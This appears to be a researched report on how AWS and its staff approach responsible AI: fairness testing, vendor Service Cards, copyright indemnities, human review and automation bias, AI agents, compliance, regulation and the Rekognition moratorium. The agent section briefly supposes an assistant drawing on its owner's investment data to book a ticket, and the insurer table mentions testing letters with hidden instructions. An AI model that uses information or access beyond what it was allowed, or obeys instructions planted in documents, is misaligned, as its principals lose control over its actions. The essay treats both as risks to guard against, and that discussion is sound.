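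A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still leave one of them worse off. For example, a lender's system might make 50 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in each of two age groups, but wrongly refuse 40 people in the older group and only 10 in the younger one. The lender has to decide which errors matter most, because it usually can't equalise every measure of error. If the groups repay at different rates, at least some measures will differ unless the predictions are perfect.

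Wynn also said that AWS wants to see "no statistical difference" in output between groups. That is a weak standard when one group is small. If a system fails 20 of 500 customers in one group and 4 of 40 in another, the failure rates are 4% and 10%, but the difference is not significant under a standard test. It would be significant if the second group had 400 people and the same 10% failure rate. A company should therefore report the size of each group along with the result.

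Open-ended text is harder to test than loan decisions because many replies can be acceptable and the same model can answer the same question differently. When a tester changes only the customer's name or dialect, a difference between two replies may therefore be due to chance. A workable test needs a few hundred realistic requests and several replies to each version. Graders who cannot see the name then score whether each reply is correct, complete and polite. This costs far more than running Clarify on loan decisions, and a company that uses another model as the grader to save money must check that model for bias too.

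Testing the decision behind the text often helps. If a chatbot sorts complaints into urgent and routine before replying, the company can count how often it gets that wrong for each group, even though the replies are hard to score.

### Service Cards and copyright promises

A company that rents a model depends on its vendor for much of the evidence about it. AWS provides this mainly through AI Service Cards, first released in late 2022 on the day Wynn spoke to Quinn. She compared them to model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model, but said a model card wasn't enough because one service may use several models. A Service Card describes the intended use of the whole service, how well it performs and how to get the best results from it. Wynn added that writing the cards makes AWS's teams test their models and understand their data.

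The cards help a buyer rule out unsuitable uses early. But the vendor writes them and chooses the tests, and they can't show how the service performs with a particular company's customers and documents. They cover only AWS's own services and models, so a company that rents another developer's model through Bedrock also needs that developer's documents.

A copyright indemnity is a vendor's promise to defend a business customer, and usually to pay the settlement or judgment, if someone claims that the model's output infringes their copyright. Filters and cards don't deal with this risk well. Some indemnities also cover claims about training data. AWS, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer some form of this indemnity to paying business customers.

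Vendors' indemnities generally don't cover material the customer supplied, output the customer altered, or copying the customer intended or should have noticed. Many also exclude trademark claims. Microsoft requires customers to use specified safeguards, so a company that switches off a filter can lose its indemnity as well as the filter's protection. AWS's indemnity applies to listed Amazon services, and another developer's model on Bedrock generally comes under that developer's terms. An indemnity also won't make up for an advertising campaign that a company has to withdraw.

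### People who check the output

Wynn says a great deal about people but little about having them check a model's answers. She comes closest in her article in the World Economic Forum's *Towards responsible AI* (2023), where she wrote that people "will be the stewards of responsible AI". She advised companies to plan before release how to collect feedback and how to roll a system back and recover if something went wrong. She also suggested asking employee resource groups, such as networks for disabled or minority staff, for their views at various stages of a product's life. In late 2025 she told MENA Tech that processes should "embed checks into the lifecycle", but did not say which checks a person should make.

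Wynn's colleagues give more specific advice. In AWS's *Responsible AI Best Practices*, Tom Godden describes three arrangements for human oversight. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, a human on the loop supervises and can step in, and a human over the loop has final authority. He tells companies to choose based on how critical and complex the decisions are. At a bank, for example, an employee might approve every letter refusing a loan but only monitor a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours.

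Others at Amazon are less keen on human review. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), AWS warns that manual moderation can be "error-prone and tedious", a claim that also helps it sell the filters. According to The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security’s Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*, Brandwine said that Amazon was "not huge fans of human-in-the-loop" and that people who approve things repeatedly soon do it badly. The Executive Brief is a secondary source, but the consultancy BCG similarly complained in 2025 that companies rely on human oversight without designing it.

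Research supports the worry. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% in diagnostic accuracy and the others about 85%, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI and could ignore the advice. The study is small, but it tests what companies ask reviewers to do, and it suggests that training alone does not make people catch plausible mistakes.

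Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

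A large study of programmers is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. Programmers also have automated tests that catch many errors, and people reviewing letters to customers usually have no such tests.

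Most chatbots produce too many answers for staff to review them all. Reviewing 10,000 answers a day at one minute each would take about 21 full-time employees. If staff read only the answers that a filter blocks, they will recover some good ones but see none of the false answers that got through. The bank should also have them read a random sample of delivered answers. In the worked example above, where 2.8% of delivered answers are hallucinated, a sample of 100 would contain about three, enough for reviewers to see that the filter is missing some. The bank can also test its reviewers by adding answers it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

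### When the system acts

In *re:Invent 2025*, Kearns placed AI systems on a scale from ordinary conversation, through agents that plan their own steps towards a goal, to systems that could take irreversible actions with unlimited access to outside resources. Human oversight has to come earlier as a system moves along that scale. A person who reads a system's answer an hour late can still send a correction, but that may be too late if the system has already paid a refund or signed a contract.

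Helena Yin Koeppl of AWS gives the example of a system that checks each invoice against a purchase order, tax caps and spending limits, records the routine low-value ones automatically, and sends exceptions and large amounts to a person. This uses human attention far better than asking someone to approve every invoice, but errors below the threshold for review can add up. If the system wrongly accepts 1% of 10,000 invoices worth $200 each, the company loses $20,000 without anyone seeing a large payment. The system therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

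Errors also accumulate within a single task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps, if the mistakes are independent. Someone who approves only the last step may not see where the agent went wrong. Kearns described an AI assistant that might consider its owner's investments when deciding whether to buy a first-class ticket, which a human assistant would know not to do. The owner could approve the ticket without learning that the agent had used that information.

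A company that uses an AI agent has to limit which files and accounts the agent can reach, record each step it takes, and require a person's approval before any action that the company can't reverse. Wynn's 2023 question about rollback and recovery is more useful here than her comments on filters, because to answer it a company has to find out before release which of the agent's actions it could undo.

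## Adapting a company's responsible AI programme to foundation models

Somebody in a company has to decide which checks an AI system needs, pay for them and act on the results. Wynn told MENA Tech that this takes work on culture, people, processes and technology together. She said people need clear roles and skills, processes should include checks from design to daily use, and tools should support those choices "rather than fight them". A company that only buys a filter has not addressed culture, people or processes.

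Wynn recommends the same three first steps to every company. It should choose its dimensions of responsible AI, such as fairness and veracity, and decide how to measure each one. It needs leaders who will fund the work and hold teams accountable, "not just sponsor experiments". It should also educate every team that works with AI, beginning with a shared definition of responsible AI.

In the first step, the bank with the fee chatbot might set a rule that no more than 1% of the chatbot's answers about fees may be wrong in a monthly sample. In the second, it would make a named executive responsible for switching the chatbot off if it misses that target, because the target would have little effect otherwise. In the third, it would teach branch staff how to report a wrong answer.

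### Who owns the programme

Wynn told The AI Economy in May 2024 that responsible AI is "everyone's responsibility". Product managers work out what fairness requires, the people who curate data make sure it reflects all communities, and testers check the system against the original requirements. When a company rents its model, the data curators have no training data to curate, so they look after the documents the model retrieves and the examples the company uses for testing.

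If everyone in a company shares responsibility for this work, the danger is that no one will do it. Wynn told MENA Tech that there is "no single perfect answer" about who should oversee it. A security or risk department that already handles audits is a natural choice, but the legal department or a new centre of excellence could also take it on. She did not say who may overrule a product team that wants to release a system. A risk department can often delay a launch, while a centre of excellence may only be able to advise.

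The Responsible AI Champions programme that she created at AWS has the same limit. It brings together staff from different roles, teaches them the main issues and AWS's strategy, and sends them back to their teams and customers as "ambassadors", who can spread knowledge but can't stop a release.

After the first three steps, Wynn scales the programme to how heavily a company uses AI, how mature it is and how many applications it runs. She says a small startup should not copy everything a global enterprise does. This is sensible, but her criteria leave out how much harm each application could do. A ten-person startup that screens job applicants needs stricter tests than a large retailer that uses AI to summarise meetings.

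### What procurement should ask

Wynn did not tell MENA Tech which questions procurement staff should ask a vendor. The risks of foundation models suggest these:

- How did the developer obtain the training data, and which copyright claims will the vendor cover?
- Does the vendor keep prompts and documents, and does it train on them?
- How well does the model do this particular task, in the languages the company's customers use?
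- Which filters are on by default, and how much do they miss?
- How much notice will the vendor give before it changes or retires the model?
- Will it report security breaches and serious failures, including those at other customers?

European law now helps with the first question. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to give technical documentation to companies that build on the models. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. But the summaries are broad, so a company may learn that a model was trained on scraped websites but not whether the company's customers are well represented in the data.

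Buyers need to run their own tests even when a vendor gives good answers. Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, an essay by Kearns and his fellow computer scientist Aaron Roth, gives the example of a hospital that uses a vendor's speech transcription for doctors' notes. New imaging equipment on one floor makes a noise that the vendor didn't test for, so the transcripts get worse there, possibly much worse for some accents than for others. The hospital can test for this problem even though the vendor can't foresee it.

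### Which checks carry over

Wynn told Tech Brew in September 2023 that her message to customers "hasn't changed". But a month later, she wrote in her World Economic Forum article that generative AI "poses unique challenges" and has more potential for unintended outcomes. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how a company organises the work and the second is about what it has to check.

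Her two customer examples, the insurer with biased data and the cosmetics company, come from the older kind of work. AWS created a training programme for the insurer from AWS material and outside sources, and discussed with the cosmetics company how to handle feedback. She gave no results for either. The training programme assumes that the insurer's staff build the model, so it would help less with a model from an outside provider.

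In a 2023 essay for AWS, Kearns explained what gets harder with foundation models. A lender training its own model can limit the gap between the rates at which it refuses creditworthy men and women, say to one percentage point, and then check the result.

A language model has no such obvious target. Kearns imagines asking one to continue a sentence about a Dr. Hanson studying a patient's chart. One possible rule is that the model should write "he" and "she" equally often, but the same rule might then apply to nurses, pilots and carpenters, and it would make no sense if the prompt described Dr. Hanson as having a beard.

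Kearns and Hallinan discussed the same problem in a talk at re:Invent in late 2023. According to AWS's summary, they recommended defining each use narrowly, considering its level of risk, and involving the people it affects. With a narrow definition, a company can use much of the old test again. For example, a lender that uses a language model for one type of loan decision can again count wrong refusals.

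Suppose an insurer uses a model to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. It used to train its own model on past claims, but now it rents a foundation model that reads each customer's letter. The insurer tests the new model on 4,000 old claims that it knows were honest, half of them written by native English speakers. The model wrongly flags 60 of the native speakers' claims (3%) and 120 of the other 2,000 (6%).

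With its own model, the insurer could have done the same count, but it could also have examined the old claims, perhaps found that investigators used to pursue immigrants more often, and corrected the data. With the rented model, it sees the gap but can't trace the cause. It can change the instructions or try another model. It can also have the foundation model copy only the date, amount and type of damage into a form, and let the insurer's own small model decide. This keeps the customer's English from influencing the decision directly, though the insurer still has to check that the form is equally accurate for both groups.

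| Check | Insurer's own model | Rented foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed, and is AI needed? | Ask before building | Ask before buying |
| Bias in training data | Inspect past claims | Read the vendor's documents and test outputs more heavily |
| Wrong flags by group | Count them | Count them, with several runs per letter |
| Closing a gap | Correct the data and retrain | Change the instructions, model or task |
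| Explaining a flag | Show which facts counted most | Have an employee check the stated reason against the letter |
| Invented facts | Not needed | Compare the model's summary with the letter |
| Hidden instructions in a letter | Not needed | Include such letters in the tests |
| Vendor's updates | Not needed | Rerun the tests before switching |

Wynn's claim is fair for the first row and for the number of wrong flags. But an insurer would be wrong to conclude from it that its existing checks were enough.

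### Responsible AI as part of compliance

Large companies already have governance, risk and compliance (GRC) functions, which set rules, track risks and show that the company follows the law. Wynn's June 2024 talk at re:Inforce, which featured Anthropic, was about making responsible AI part of that work. According to a DQIndia article, she wanted companies to build GRC into AI development instead of reacting to problems afterwards. The article's recommendations cover culture, organisational structures, technology and continuous training, much like the programme she described to MENA Tech 18 months later.

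For the insurer, the GRC entry for unfair fraud flags might make the head of claims responsible, require a test every quarter and require the insurer to stop using the system if the gap between groups exceeds one percentage point. An auditor could then ask for the test results. This is a good remedy for the vagueness of "everyone's responsibility", but an auditor can easily confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was the wrong test.

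DQIndia credits constitutional AI to Amazon, though AWS itself lists it among Anthropic's techniques. In this method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against written principles and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements guide further training.

The mistake could mislead a buyer into thinking that adopting a list of principles as company policy has the same effect as this training. A company that rents Anthropic's Claude gets the results of the training, but it still needs instructions, tests and people to apply its policy to its own system.

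### What companies say and do

Wynn told Tech Brew in November 2023 that some companies already treat trust as part of their business, while others have had public trouble with an AI system and want to avoid more bad publicity. A third group, she said, sees the need for responsible AI but hesitates, and may need regulation to push it. She did not estimate how many companies belong to each group.

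Wynn was discussing a survey of US business leaders that AWS had commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. *AWS Study Finds Increasing Focus on Responsible AI* (Kerravala, 2023) reported that 47% planned to invest more in responsible AI in 2024 and 10% planned to invest less. But AWSInsider's *AWS-Backed Survey Finds Orgs Lagging on 'Responsible AI' Despite Risk* reported that only a quarter had started planning, and 63% said their company had no team for it. Thirty-nine per cent said they would provide training, Wynn's favourite first step, and the same share said they wouldn't.

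The press reports give no sample size, so the precision of these figures is unknown. The 47% figure also measures only an intention to spend, not whether anyone spent the money or whether it made a system safer.

AWS's 2025 Generative AI Adoption Index surveyed 3,739 senior IT decision-makers in nine countries and found that 60% of organisations had appointed a dedicated AI executive. AWS describes the executive's job as speeding up adoption and managing its complexity, and the earlier survey questioned different kinds of people, so the figure is little evidence that organisations had filled the gap in responsible AI teams. The index is more useful on how companies get their AI. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and 58% planned to build applications on existing models, 55% planned to build on models they had trained further with their own data, and 40% planned to use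 models off the shelf.

Surveys from outside AWS suggest the risks are common. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 51% of respondents at organisations using AI reported at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported problems caused by inaccurate AI output. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its figures depend on what respondents know and admit.

A New York City law provides better evidence of what companies do. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the others were not necessarily breaking it. But in December 2025, state auditors reported at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the city's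 own review had found one. Wynn's hesitant group may need enforcement as well as regulation.

### Does responsibility slow innovation?

Wynn's view, as summarised by Tech Talks Daily, is that responsible AI "is not about slowing innovation". The evidence is mixed. CIO Dive reports a survey by AWS and the consultancy Accenture in which more than four in five organisations expected responsible AI to improve employee trust and drive innovation. The figure measures expectations rather than results, and both firms profit from those expectations. Nearly three-quarters of the companies had paused an AI project because of its risks. Some of those pauses may have resulted from caution, and others from considering the risks too late.

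Rules meant to protect people can reduce the number of new products. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that Europe's 2018 privacy law caused about a third of apps to leave the store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps may have had little value, and a voluntary programme is different from a legal requirement. Still, a company that checks its systems properly will delay some and cancel others. Wynn's position is easier to defend if she means that an early check usually costs less than withdrawing a product later.

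### Diverse teams and bias training

In her World Economic Forum article, Wynn called for more diverse teams and for training on implicit bias, and noted that women held only 26% of data and AI jobs. The best experiment only partly supports her view that diversity and training make AI systems less biased, but there are good reasons to open these jobs to more people whatever the effect on bias.

Cowgill and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, had about 400 AI engineers write programs that predicted people's mathematics scores. They randomly varied what the engineers received, including better training data, reminders about bias, technical advice and different incentives. They compared 8.2 million predictions with the real scores. Biased training data caused most of the bias. Neither female and minority engineers nor engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias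 wrote less biased programs than others.

One result does favour mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. Hiring a mixed team brings this benefit only if the company also combines its members' work.

Better training data helped most in the experiment, which is discouraging for companies that rent models because they can't change the vendor's data. They can still choose who judges the output. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that people with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A company that asks a narrow group to label its test answers may therefore build that group's views into its filter. Wynn's suggestion to consult employee resource groups is useful here, although staff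 are a poor substitute for customers.

The evidence for general bias training is weaker. Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training*, tested a one-hour course on about 3,000 employees of a global company. It changed some attitudes but had little effect on behaviour. The course did not cover AI, and teaching engineers to run a particular fairness test may well work better.

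### Regulation and refusing a use

Wynn has long expected regulation to be imperfect. She told Tech Brew in 2023 that the first laws should include ways to revise them, such as working groups. DQIndia reports that in 2024 she urged companies to help shape new rules as well as obey them. That advice suits Amazon better than a small firm with no policy staff. By late 2025 she thought regulation would never keep pace with technology, but she was encouraged that many lawmakers were focusing on harms instead of particular models or techniques.

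The EU AI Act only partly fits that description. Its strictest duties apply to risky uses such as hiring and credit, but it also regulates general-purpose models directly, with extra duties for the most powerful ones. A company can come under the strict rules without building a model. For example, if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the Act can treat it as the tool's provider.

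The EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since then, it has also required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough to do so, which made Wynn's education step a legal duty. The duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027 and loosening the education duty. Companies need to check the current timetable. In the United States, many rules come from states. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in decisions such as hiring.

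A company can also refuse a use that the law allows. Wynn's example is Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service. She cites the potential for misuse, but Amazon gave a more limited reason at the time. When it announced a one-year moratorium in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, it said this might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely.

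For two years, critics had been asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition service, to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80% instead of the 99% Amazon recommended for police work. In 2019 Raji and Buolamwini reported that the service misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women 31% of the time but made no such errors with lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed that test too and continued to sell Rekognition to police.

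The moratorium is therefore a poor example of an internal programme catching a problem early, although the company did give up sales. The ACLU welcomed it but said the threat to civil rights would not disappear in a year. The moratorium covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and similar content in images.
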